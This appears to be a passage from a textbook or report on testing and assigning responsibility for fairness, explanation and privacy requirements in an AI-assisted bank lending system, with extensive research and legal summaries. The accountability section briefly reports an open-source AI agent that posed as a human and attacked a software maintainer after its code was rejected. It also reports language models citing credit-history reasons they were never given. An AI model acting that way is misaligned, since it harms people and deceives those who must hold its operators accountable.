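4. It repeats this with new applicants until the margin of error, *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*r*), is small enough. Here *r* is the number of applicants so far, *p* is the share it has counted, and *z* depends on the confidence required (1.96 for 95%).

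The final value of *p* is the causal discrimination score. Themis also calculates a group discrimination score, the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates among the groups. Both scores can be calculated without knowing the right decision for an applicant, which makes the test easy to automate.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight decision systems, and 12 of the versions came from research on avoiding discrimination. One decision tree, trained to be fair by gender, had a group score (the difference in approval rates between men and women) of only 0.52%. Its causal score (the share of decisions that change when only gender is changed) was 11.27%. The scores can differ this much when effects in opposite directions cancel out. If being a man helps in 5.9% of cases and being a woman helps in 5.4%, gender changes 11.3% of decisions, but approval rates differ by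 only half a percentage point. The same tree had a causal score of 38.40% for race.

The scores are estimates, so small differences between them mean little. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the true group score can't exceed the causal score when Themis covers every possible input, yet some of their measured group scores exceeded the causal scores by up to 1.7 points.

The theorem doesn't hold for real applicants. If older people have larger savings, a program that ignores age can still approve them more often, even though its causal score for age is zero. A bank therefore needs both kinds of test. It also needs to restrict the invented applicants to plausible ones, or Themis may waste tests on 20-year-olds with 30 years of work experience.

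### Successors for language models

To test a language model, the tester changes words in a prompt instead of values in a table. *GenFair* (2025) removes, negates or replaces characteristics in the prompt, such as "female" in a request to assess a loan application from a female applicant. A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so the tester cannot rely on checking whether two outputs are identical.

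*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a framework for testing the fairness of large language models. Each test case records the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's version and settings, and a fairness threshold. CAFFE writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the social group they mention, then measures how similar the answers are in meaning. The test fails if the similarity is below the threshold. CAFFE detected up to 60% more fairness violations than an earlier method that also altered prompts.

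The format suits requirements because the tester must write down the conditions under which a result holds. Similarity in meaning is a weaker basis for judging loans, because it could miss a small difference in wording, such as between "career break" and "unstable work history". Some differences between answers are also appropriate, as with CAFFE's example prompts about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men. Parziale and colleagues describe CAFFE as a test of the model, independent of the software around it.

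In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of wording by asking language models for a decision and a list of standard reason codes. They took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four models twice, once with its real neighbourhood data and once with data from a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's finances stayed the same, and the prompts never mentioned the applicant's race.

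Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often than the altered versions. The largest gap was for applications from Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered versions. Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood data cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

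These results don't show how a current commercial model would behave. The four models were small, and the prompts left out credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. The matched areas could also differ slightly in relative income. But the experiment is strong evidence that a fairness instruction in a prompt doesn't replace testing.

### Sending matched applicants through the whole process

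The same idea also works with human testers. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Justice sent 50 pairs of testers to bank branches in Virginia and New York. Each pair had one Black and one white tester, who separately asked about financing for a fictional small business with good credit. According to the CFPB, the white testers' credit profiles were similar to or weaker than the Black testers'.

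In matched-pair tests of small business lending, bank staff expressed interest in an application from 40% of white testers but only 23% of Black testers, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases Study on Differential Treatment* (2024). Staff were also more likely to suggest products the tester hadn't asked for, such as business credit cards, to Black testers than to white testers. Testing a credit model could not have revealed these differences, because they arose before anyone applied. CFPB's *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024) warns against generalising the results to other lenders or to the banks in the study, because testers made only one pair of visits to each branch.

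At the fictional bank, matched files could help show whether the 12-point gap in final approvals comes from how officers treat the two groups or from real differences between the referred applicants. The bank could write 100 files in two versions each, one with details that suggest group A and one with details that suggest group B, and give the versions to different officers. Suppose the officers approve only the group A version of 15 files and only the group B version of five. If they were ignoring group membership, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

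This test needs far fewer files than a comparison of real applicants, because the two versions are otherwise the same. The officers should know that such tests happen, but not when. The bank also has to keep the invented files out of its statistics and future training data.

Matched applications can also reveal problems that arise from how software components interact. In the earlier example, nationality affected the bank's decision only through the identity score, so a test of the credit model alone would miss the effect. The bank could detect it by changing the nationality on an application and sending both versions through the whole loan system. An invented person would normally fail the identity check, so the vendor would need to provide test identities.

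### Does the explanation match the model?

A tester can check an explanation of the credit model by changing the inputs it names. In the earlier example, SHAP ranked the applicant's debt payments above her missed payments. Replacing her debt payments with the average lowers her estimated risk by six points, and doing the same with her missed payments lowers it by five, so the ranking is right. The explanation would fail if changing the top-ranked input barely changed the estimate.

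Another test of an explanation method replaces the trained model with one whose parameters are random. If the explanation stays almost the same, it can't be describing what the model learned.

Reasons written by a language model need an additional check, because the model may invent them. In the mortgage experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave the models no credit history. Yet when a model adapted for finance refused both the original and the altered version of an application from a Black area in Georgia, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals and 45.9% of the altered versions. A test could reject any reason that doesn't correspond to data the model received.

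Reasons can also differ between groups when decisions don't. Mistral-7B refused the two versions of applications at almost the same rate. But among the New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave "Other" as a reason, which an applicant can't correct or dispute, for 51.3% of the versions with data from Hispanic areas and 7.7% of those with data from white areas. Fairness instructions made such differences more common. Across the four models, the number of comparisons with a significant excess of "Other" rose from 20 to 35 out of 60 when the prompt required compliance with lending law.

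The bank can also compare the changes listed in its letters to refused applicants. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) proposes measuring the smallest feasible change that would get each refused applicant approved. Approval rates could be equal even if the typical refused man had to reduce his monthly debt payments by €150 and the typical refused woman by €300.

### Does it help the reader?

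An accurate explanation can make people worse at spotting a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they were less able to notice and correct its large errors, apparently because they had too much information. Testing only whether people understood the model would therefore have favoured the version that led to worse decisions.

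The bank's test with 50 adults comes closer to measuring what applicants need, which is to find a wrong figure in a letter and know how to challenge it. But a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. If 70% of all readers could find the error, the letter would still have about an 8% chance of reaching the 80% pass mark. If exactly 80% could, it would pass only 58% of the time. To be almost sure of passing, the bank would need a letter in which about 90% of readers could find the error.

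Some of the test letters should contain no errors. Otherwise a design that made people suspicious of every figure would get a perfect score. To choose between two designs, the bank could randomly assign each person to one of them. It would need about 80 people per design to tell a success rate of 80% from one of 60%.

For loan officers, the equivalent trial uses old files with known mistakes and compares officers who see the explanation with officers who see only the estimate. It measures how many wrong estimates each group overrides and how many right ones each group leaves alone. The officers' opinion of the explanation is useful for improving the screen, but it shouldn't decide whether the requirement is met.

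### Attacking the model

In a simple membership-inference test, the tester flags records as likely training data if the model makes its smallest errors on them. Planting invented records makes the results easier to interpret, because the tester knows exactly which ones were in the training data.

Suppose the tester invents 11,000 borrowers and adds a random 1,000 of them to the 8,000 real ones. The bank trains a test model on these 9,000 records with its usual procedure and discards the model afterwards. The attack flags 50 of the 1,000 added records, a true positive rate of 5%, and 10 of the 10,000 records left out, a false positive rate of 0.1%.

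These results refute a claim that the training procedure satisfies differential privacy with an ε of 1. The definition implies that

true positive rate ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × false positive rate + δ

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most 0.27%. This attack achieved 5%, which is 50 times its false positive rate, so ε must be at least ln(50), or about 3.9. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because even the least favourable ends of the 95% margins of error, a true positive rate of about 3.7% and a false positive rate of about 0.18%, imply an ε of at least 3.0. The procedure would also fail the bank's own limit of 2.

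Average accuracy would have hidden the problem. If half of the records were in the training data, this attack would classify only about 52% of all records correctly, little better than guessing. But nearly all of the records it flagged would in fact be from the training data. For the people those records describe, being identified confidently and correctly matters more than the attack's failure on everyone else.

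A weak result would prove much less, so the tester should make the attack as strong as possible by planting some unusual records, like the elderly pilot's. The bank can't plant records in the training data of a language model it buys, but it can ask the supplier for test results and run the same kind of test on any further training it does itself.

### Searching the system

The tester can find many leaks outside the model by using the test application with an invented surname described earlier. But a text search won't find a surname inside a payslip stored as an image, so the tester should also look for copies of the file itself. A unique phrase in the file, such as an invented employer's name, can show whether one applicant's details appear in the summary of another's application.

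To test access, the tester signs in as a loan officer and tries to open an application that the system referred to someone else. The attempt should fail and appear in the access log. The tester should also try less obvious routes, such as changing the application number in the page's address or asking the summarising tool about another applicant.

Erasure tests should include backups. The bank may delete someone's records from every active store and then restore them from an old backup after a fault. To check for this, the tester can restore a backup in a separate environment, apply the bank's list of erasures and search for the records again. The next training run should also exclude the erased records.

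### What should trigger a retest

The bank should run its model tests before each release and its system tests on a schedule. It should also retest after some changes that don't involve retraining the credit model.

| What changes | What to retest |
|---|---|
| A threshold or business rule | Approval rates by group, using stored applications |
| The vendor's identity check | Matched applications through the whole system |
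| The wording of the letter | Readers' ability to find errors |
| The hardware or software that runs a language model | The model's fairness and the accuracy of its reasons |
| The share of applicants referred to officers | The limit on differences between officers' approval rates |
| Several complaints with the same cause | The requirement that the complaints concern |

The hardware that runs a model can also affect its decisions. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept models, records and thresholds fixed and changed how computers carried out the calculations. For one language model, standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same result as more precise arithmetic in all 204,204 decisions. But a larger language model selected 54% of people instead of 45% when it was run in a faster, less precise way. In one audit, the gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from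 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, which changed the result from fail to pass under a five-point limit.

At the fixed thresholds, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed had been too close to the limit to be reliable, given the number of people in the data, so Zhang and Chu don't conclude that the faster version was fairer. The bank should test the version it will run, and it shouldn't rely heavily on a result just inside the limit.

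Between tests, the bank can watch for changes in the data. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues includes drift detection, which compares incoming data with earlier data, and continued checks of the final product. Drift detection can give an early warning because it doesn't need repayment outcomes, which may take a year or more to arrive. However, it can't show whether a change is harmful. A sudden increase in self-employed applicants, for example, may result from a successful advertisement.

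### False alarms

Frequent testing produces false alarms. Suppose the bank compares approval rates for five protected characteristics in two repayment bands every quarter, using a 5% significance level. If the ten comparisons are independent and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Over a year, it is about 87%.

The bank could divide the 5% threshold by the 40 comparisons it makes in a year, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But it would then need about twice as many applicants to detect the same gap. Agarwal and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict threshold to each result down the list. This suits monitoring, where missing a real problem is worse than investigating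 an occasional false alarm.

Testing data repeatedly as it accumulates causes a similar problem. If an analyst tests the applications received so far at five points during a quarter and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. The analyst should either wait until the quarter ends or use a method designed for repeated testing.

The bank's own requirement sets a limit on the measured gap without mentioning significance at all. With 500 men and 500 women in a band and a true gap of three points, the measured gap would exceed five points in about a quarter of all quarters. The requirement should therefore say what happens next:

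> The bank shall start an investigation within ten working days of measuring a gap above five points. It shall treat the gap as a breach if the gap exceeds five points in two consecutive quarters, or if its entire 95% confidence interval lies above five points.

If the true gap is three points, two such quarters in a row would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A true gap of 12 points would start an investigation in about 99% of quarters. The bank should set this rule before it sees any results, so that nobody can choose a convenient one afterwards.

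### Requirements that resist testing

For some requirements, the best available evidence is a record or an inspection. Buscemi and colleagues classify limits on purpose, access rights, deletion policies and plain language as controls rather than tests. The bank can test the last three by trying to open a restricted file, searching for deleted data and asking people to read a letter. But no test can show that data scientists have never used past loans for marketing. An auditor would have to compare the access log with a list of approved projects and question the people named in the log.

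The same is true of the identity vendor's promise not to combine applicants' details with those from other banks. Besides the contract, the bank would need an independent audit of the vendor and perhaps a right to visit.

The bank would learn more about whether it treats refused applicants with dignity by interviewing them and reviewing complaints than by checking that each letter names a contact, although people who complain may not be typical.

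Matched files let the bank partly test fairness towards very small groups without waiting for enough applicants, which might take years. The tester writes the files, so the bank can run 100 pairs for a group from which it has received only three applications.

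## Who inside an organisation writes, owns and checks these requirements

The bank's matched-file test needs someone to write the files, slip them into the loan officers' work and act on the result. None of these tasks clearly belongs to the data scientists, the lending department or the compliance lawyers. A precise, testable requirement can still have no effect if nobody is responsible for it.

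### Deciding, building, checking and answering

Being responsible for a requirement can mean deciding what it should be, building a system that meets it, checking whether the system does, or answering for a failure. For the bank's five-point limit on the approval gap between men and women, each of these tasks could belong to a different person or to nobody.

| Responsibility | Who could have it | How it could fall to nobody |
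|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the limit | The product manager, advised by lawyers and the risk department | The lawyers wait for a proposal, the product manager waits for legal advice, and a data scientist picks a number |
| Building a system that meets it | The data scientists for the model, and the lending department for the officers' procedures | The data scientists adjust the model, and the lending department never hears about the limit |
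| Checking final approval rates | A tester from outside both departments | The data scientists test the model, and everyone assumes that this covers the whole system |
| Answering for a breach | The head of lending | The head of lending blames the model, and the data scientists blame the officers |

It makes sense for different people to build and check a model, because the builders have a reason to read a borderline result generously. But whoever answers for the gap needs some power over the people who can change it. A head of lending who can retrain loan officers but can't delay a new model will have to answer for something they don't control.

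*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of accountability in which a person must explain and justify their conduct to someone, such as a regulator, who can ask questions and pass judgement. The person may also face consequences. Naming the head of lending in a document doesn't make them accountable in this sense if nobody ever asks about the approval gap or if a bad answer has no consequences.

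The paper lists four familiar obstacles to accountability: so many people contribute to a system that none seems answerable, people blame a bug, people blame a convenient target, and owners take the system's benefits while disclaiming liability for its harms. At the bank, the convenient target would probably be a loan officer, who made the final decision but didn't choose the model or the 4% threshold.

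Nguyen and colleagues also argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try, until the arrangement changes. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to develop 20 questions for spotting such cases, then applied the questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One OpenClaw agent had attacked the maintainer of a software project after code it submitted was rejected. The agent used a human identity and nobody could identify its operator, so the only visible culprit was the agent itself, which cannot be punished.

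A bank is in a better position, since a regulator can question its managers. The AI Act makes the bank responsible for its credit model's compliance, but this doesn't determine which employee must explain a 12-point gap. A data scientist isn't answerable for a model just because they know the most about it. The organisation has to make someone answerable, and it should do so before anything goes wrong.

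### Where requirements get lost between teams

Nahar and Lewis (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. Twenty-three of the participants worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering, and most worked outside the largest technology companies. Ten participants later commented on a draft of the findings and broadly agreed with it.

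Thirteen of the organisations built a model first and designed a product around it. Their data scientists often gathered the requirements and concentrated on those that affected the model. One team's customers liked the results but not the way the system looked and worked. Another 13 organisations started with a product and added a model. Their product teams sometimes made promises without consulting the data scientists, and one project manager wanted to claim that a model would produce no false positives.

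Even when a product team had clear requirements, it often failed to translate them into requirements for the model. One model team didn't know which cases its model was supposed to cover, so it couldn't decide which data to use. The remaining two organisations developed the product and model in parallel and reported fewer problems, but two are too few to show that this approach is better.

The requirements that did reach the model teams mostly concerned accuracy, security and privacy. The privacy requirements usually came from data owners or the law. Only two people on model teams had received any fairness requirement, and nine other interviewees said fairness wasn't a concern for them yet.

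Model teams also usually didn't feel responsible for testing a quality nobody had asked them for, and several thought their job ended when they delivered an accurate model. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole system either. Some gave the task to an existing quality-assurance team that had never tested a product with machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected data from their systems in use, and the model team couldn't always see those data.

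The fictional bank could easily miss its 12-point gap in this way, because neither team would check the officers' decisions.

Differences in vocabulary also caused misunderstandings. Data scientists often use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers use it to mean response time. If the bank required equal performance for men and women, the data scientists might compare error rates and the engineers might compare response times.

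Nahar and Lewis interviewed few managers and no clients, and in several organisations they spoke to only one person. The interviews also took place in 2021 or earlier, so they are better evidence of how requirements get lost than of how often this happens now.

The researchers' codebook for sorting the interviews also lists who should take part in each task. This list is their view, not a finding about what the organisations did.

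| Task | Mainly responsible | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements for the whole system | Requirements engineer, domain expert, customer, manager | Software engineer, data scientist, tester, operator |
| Checking the model's fairness and privacy | Data scientist | Domain expert, legal department, manager, tester |
| Checking the whole system's fairness and privacy | Tester | Software engineer, data scientist, domain expert, legal department, operator, manager |

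This division of work is a reasonable starting point. Data scientists have the skills to test a model, and a tester can follow an application through every part of the process. But the legal department is involved only once checking begins, which would be too late for the bank, because its lawyers have to help define "bias" before anyone can choose a threshold. The list also doesn't make anyone responsible for a failure.

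### From volunteers to job titles

Companies often use the term "responsible AI" for work on fairness, explainability, privacy and related concerns. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews from late 2019 with 26 people who did this work at 19 organisations. Fourteen worked alone, and 11 did the work outside their official jobs. One said that raising a new issue led to the question "Whose job is this?"

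Most of the interviewees' organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some interviewees got managers' attention by asking what would happen if the news outlet ProPublica found out about a problem. Others said their seniority made colleagues listen to them. A data scientist who volunteered for this work had seen ethical problems but said more senior people made the decisions.

Some people without formal authority still found ways to introduce fairness checks. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, studied 23 practitioners from 17 companies through interviews and workshops. One data scientist's company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, so the data scientist's team added fairness questions to the privacy assessment that every product team already had to complete before launch.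 People from other teams then began asking to work on fairness.

A product manager instead scored models from 1 to 10, explaining, "Engineers, they just don't like low scores." Both tactics got people to pay attention, but the data scientist didn't think relying on the privacy team would last, and other participants worried that scores left out much of what fairness means. At the fictional bank, a privacy form completed before launch would also miss an approval gap that appeared six months later.

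Participants said that managers usually overlooked this work. One machine-learning engineer wrote an introduction to fairness in their spare time, and it became standard training for new employees. Participants also said that colleagues expected fairness to need attention only once. When a designer scheduled a second workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the first.

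Companies have since created more formal jobs, and responsibility is assigned more often than it was in 2019. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. The later studies describe dedicated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, along with steering committees and more regular fairness testing. Some companies now consider documentation when they assess employees' performance.

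But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. In recent studies, specialists still describe having far fewer staff than the teams that build products. Some of their jobs are insecure, and many practitioners report burnout. The few studies that focused on regulated fields, including finance, found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

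A new job title doesn't give someone the knowledge needed to write or check these requirements. According to the 2026 review, product managers and compliance staff often felt unprepared to turn general goals into instructions for developers. Some developers ran all the fairness metrics in a software package without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

### Four ways to organise the work

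A company can set up a central review team, put specialists in its product teams, name an owner for each requirement or give someone the power to stop a release. It can also combine these approaches. The evidence for choosing between them is mainly practitioners' accounts, since only two of the 161 studies in the 2026 review ran controlled experiments.

**A central review team** is independent of the people who built the system and can apply the same standards to every product. Practitioners in the early interviews said internal review boards helped their work. Deng and colleagues found that newer committees and boards give staff clearer mandates and help connect general principles to daily tasks.

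The main drawback of a central team is its distance from product teams. More than 100 of the reviewed studies describe policies, guidelines or tools that were too abstract for the people who had to use them. Reviewers also often have to work within a product team's schedule, which may leave time for only a superficial check. If the bank's central team received only the credit model's documentation, it would not learn about the loan officers.

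**Specialists inside product teams** can influence a requirement while people are still writing it. One product manager in the 2023 study held joint reviews of a model's errors, where the product team supplied a fairness requirement for each step and the engineers gave instructions for meeting it. This avoids some of the losses between teams that Nahar and Lewis found.

A specialist who reports to the product manager may find it hard to object to a launch. Colleagues may also leave all the work to the specialist. One researcher complained that engineers and data scientists walked out of meetings and left the researcher to do most of the work.

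People with both ethical and technical competence may also be hard to find, and a small lender might not be able to hire even one. Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51 for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, and concluded that responsible development needs such people. This seems plausible, but they collected practitioners' views and didn't test whether people with both competences build better systems.

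**Naming an owner for each requirement** is the most direct way to establish who is responsible for it. Nahar and Lewis observed that better teams tended to define responsibilities and boundaries more carefully, but did not test named owners in particular. The 2026 review reports that unclear ownership still causes problems with documentation.

The owner may be blamed for a failure without having the means to prevent it. A machine-learning engineer in the 2023 study described people who felt responsible for holding a whole team to account, although their companies gave them no incentive to do so. At the bank, the owner of the five-point limit would need access to final approval data and the power to order an investigation. The bank should also attach ownership to a post rather than a person, because people leave. Some of the people interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by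 October 2020.

**The power to veto a release** makes it harder to ignore a failed test. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted employees, oversight committees, investors and board members to be able to stop a system. They argued that a company should first ask whether it should build the system at all, and that nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop.

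People who had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI recommended a veto on releases, but nobody had tested it. A junior employee may not dare to use a veto when a manager wants to launch, so participants also called for whistleblower protection. A veto also can't prevent a gap that opens after release, for example in a recession.

An absolute veto could also let a false alarm, which frequent testing makes likely, block a sound release. A power to pause a release while someone investigates seems easier to defend. The bank could combine it with a named owner and an independent check:

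> The head of lending shall own the limit on the approval gap and may order changes to the officers' procedures and the model's thresholds. A tester who reports to neither the lending department nor the data scientists shall measure the gap, and the head of lending shall report the measurement to the board every quarter. The tester may stop the release of a new model or threshold if a required test has failed or nobody has run it. Only the board may overrule the tester, and it shall record its reasons.

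A lender too small to employ an independent tester could pay an outside one, but it would still need someone on its own staff to act on the results.

### Does it matter who sets the priorities?

The people who decide on requirements may also differ in what they notice. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* reports an experiment on this with 54 software students in 27 random pairs. Each pair spent about an hour setting priorities for an imaginary financial institution's AI system for assessing credit risk and approving loans.

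The pairs rated 24 user stories, each a short description of a feature from a user's point of view. Eight of the features would promote fairness, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. One of the risky features would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. A rating of 4 meant high priority, and 1 meant very low priority or that the feature should not be built.

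After the task, the students gave demographic details anonymously. The researchers compared 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with 14 pairs in which both identified as heterosexual.

| Average number of stories per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness-promoting stories rated 4 (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky stories rated 1 (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
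| Total of these two, the "pro-fairness score" (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Errors: fairness-promoting stories rated 1 or risky stories rated 4 (out of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected about one more risky story each, but the other pairs gave top priority to more of the stories that promoted fairness. Their overall scores differed by less than half a story out of 16. In their written comments, the LGBTQ-diverse pairs emphasised inclusion more, while the other pairs focused more on the project's value and business goals.

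These results are too weak to support the paper's title. The researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after seeing the students' answers, partly because this gave two groups of similar size. The groups may also have differed in gender, income or work experience. The researchers describe the difference in errors as "not statistically significant", but they ran no significance test.

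The published averages don't quite add up either. The total score, the errors and the ratings of 2 or 3 should sum to 16 stories per pair, but they sum to 15.92 for the LGBTQ-diverse pairs and 16.08 for the others. If the mistake is in the error counts, the LGBTQ-diverse pairs would have made very slightly more errors than the others, averaging 2.23 against 2.21.

The participants were also students with no manager, budget or launch date. Professionals under pressure might behave differently, and larger groups might too.

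The combined results for all 27 pairs may be more useful to a bank. The students gave the lowest rating to only about 59% of the risky stories, even though they had studied requirements and had an hour to discuss the stories. The bank could ask a loan officer, a lawyer and a few past applicants to rate the same list of proposed features separately from the developers. Any feature that one group rejected and another wanted to build would need discussion before anyone wrote a requirement for it.

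## How responsibility is divided between companies

A bank can't drop a feature that its loan officers or past applicants object to unless it controls the software. The fictional bank built its own credit model, but many lenders buy theirs. Suppose the bank switches to a model from a vendor that serves 60 lenders, and this model overestimates the risk of lending to seasonal farm workers. The bank may suspect a problem because the farm workers its officers approve nearly always repay. But only the vendor could retrain the model, and it never learns who repaid.

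The bank could also give each application to a general-purpose language model and ask it for a probability of default. In that case the supplier might not know that anyone was using its model for lending.

### Why each company looks to the next one

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and academia about guidelines that tell engineers to consider how their systems might do harm. The engineers often thought that this was outside their power, abilities or responsibility. AI systems combine many ready-made components, and the engineers believed that some of the ethical work belonged to whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

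Fairness depends on both the vendor's training data and the thresholds each lender chooses. The vendor's engineers can therefore say that the problem lies with the lenders, and the bank's developers can say that it lies with the vendor, while neither group does anything to help the farm workers.

Widder and Nafus criticise checklists that assume an engineer can see and control a whole system. They prefer Lucy Suchman's idea of "located accountability", in which obligations come from people's actual working relationships. The vendor's engineers could owe each lender a warning about groups for which the model works badly, even though they can't guarantee fair loans. The interviews are good evidence of how engineers think about responsibility, but they don't measure how much harm results.

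A buyer may also be unaware of a risk it is supposed to manage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons. The vendor may know that its model performs poorly for farm workers but keep this confidential, or the vendor may not know either. The risk may also arise only when companies combine their technologies. For example, the vendor's software might treat a blank credit history as a bad one, while the bank's form leaves the history blank for recent immigrants.

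After something goes wrong, poor records make it hard to find the cause or the company able to fix it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. Even identifying the companies involved can be hard. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships between about 9,700 organisations, but public documents leave out private deals. A bank using a vendor's model would therefore have to ask the vendor who else supplies the model's data and components.

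### Who owes what in law

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. The GDPR divides them between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, divides them between developers and deployers.

| Company | EU AI Act | GDPR | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a finished credit model | Provider: makes the system comply, has its conformity assessed, writes the instructions and corrects faults (Article 16) | Processor, if it scores applicants only on the bank's instructions | Developer: describes intended uses, training data and known limits, and announces important updates |
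| Bank that uses the model as sold | Deployer: follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps logs (Article 26), and assesses its effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Controller: must be able to show that it uses the data lawfully | Deployer: tells applicants about the software, explains refusals, and offers correction of data and human review |
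| Bank that turns a general-purpose model into a credit model | Provider and deployer | Controller | Deployer, if it keeps the system for its own use |
| Supplier of the general-purpose model | Must agree in writing what help it will give the bank (Article 25) | Processor, if it handles prompts only on the bank's instructions | Usually no duties, unless it offers the model for such decisions |

The AI Act duties in the table are among those postponed until December 2027, and Colorado's law covers decisions made from January 2027.

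Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that that system becomes high-risk. The third condition would apply to the bank if it used a general-purpose chatbot to judge creditworthiness. The second might apply if it retrained the vendor's model on its own loans. Changing a threshold within the range that the instructions allow should not make the bank a provider.

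The company that first supplied the system then stops being its provider but has to help the new one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the first provider must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The first provider does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

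A bank that overlooked such a sentence in a chatbot's terms could take on all of a provider's duties with no right to this help. A separate paragraph still requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models and components. A supplier that rules out high-risk uses seems unlikely to sign one, so the bank should get a signed agreement before it builds anything.

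Companies can easily mistake their own role. Tao and colleagues found that reports from online compliance checkers often didn't establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer. A company's role also depends on the law. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is a provider in the EU, but Colorado's law doesn't count it as a developer.

A company's role under the GDPR depends on what it does with the data. If the vendor scores applicants for the bank, the GDPR requires a contract that limits the vendor to the bank's instructions, makes it delete or return the data afterwards and lets the bank audit it. If the vendor also uses the applications to improve a model that it sells to others, it is deciding on its own purpose, so it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

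Two exclusions in Colorado's law matter for the loan system. The law excludes money-laundering and identity checks, although it is less clear whether this still applies when a bank uses the resulting score to decide who gets a loan. It also excludes software that only summarises information for a human reviewer, unless it produces a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A summary that calls a gap in employment an "unstable work history" might count as such an inference.

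### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates the probability that people will meet their payment commitments and sells these scores to lenders. In the case that led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

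If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her a full explanation. The Wiesbaden court that heard her case pointed out that SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't explain a score without knowing how it was calculated.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that this depended on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

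Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that this makes the credit bureau responsible for the duties under Article 22 of the GDPR. That article generally prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores. The Wiesbaden court expected SCHUFA to need authorisation in German law, and seriously doubted that the existing provision was valid.

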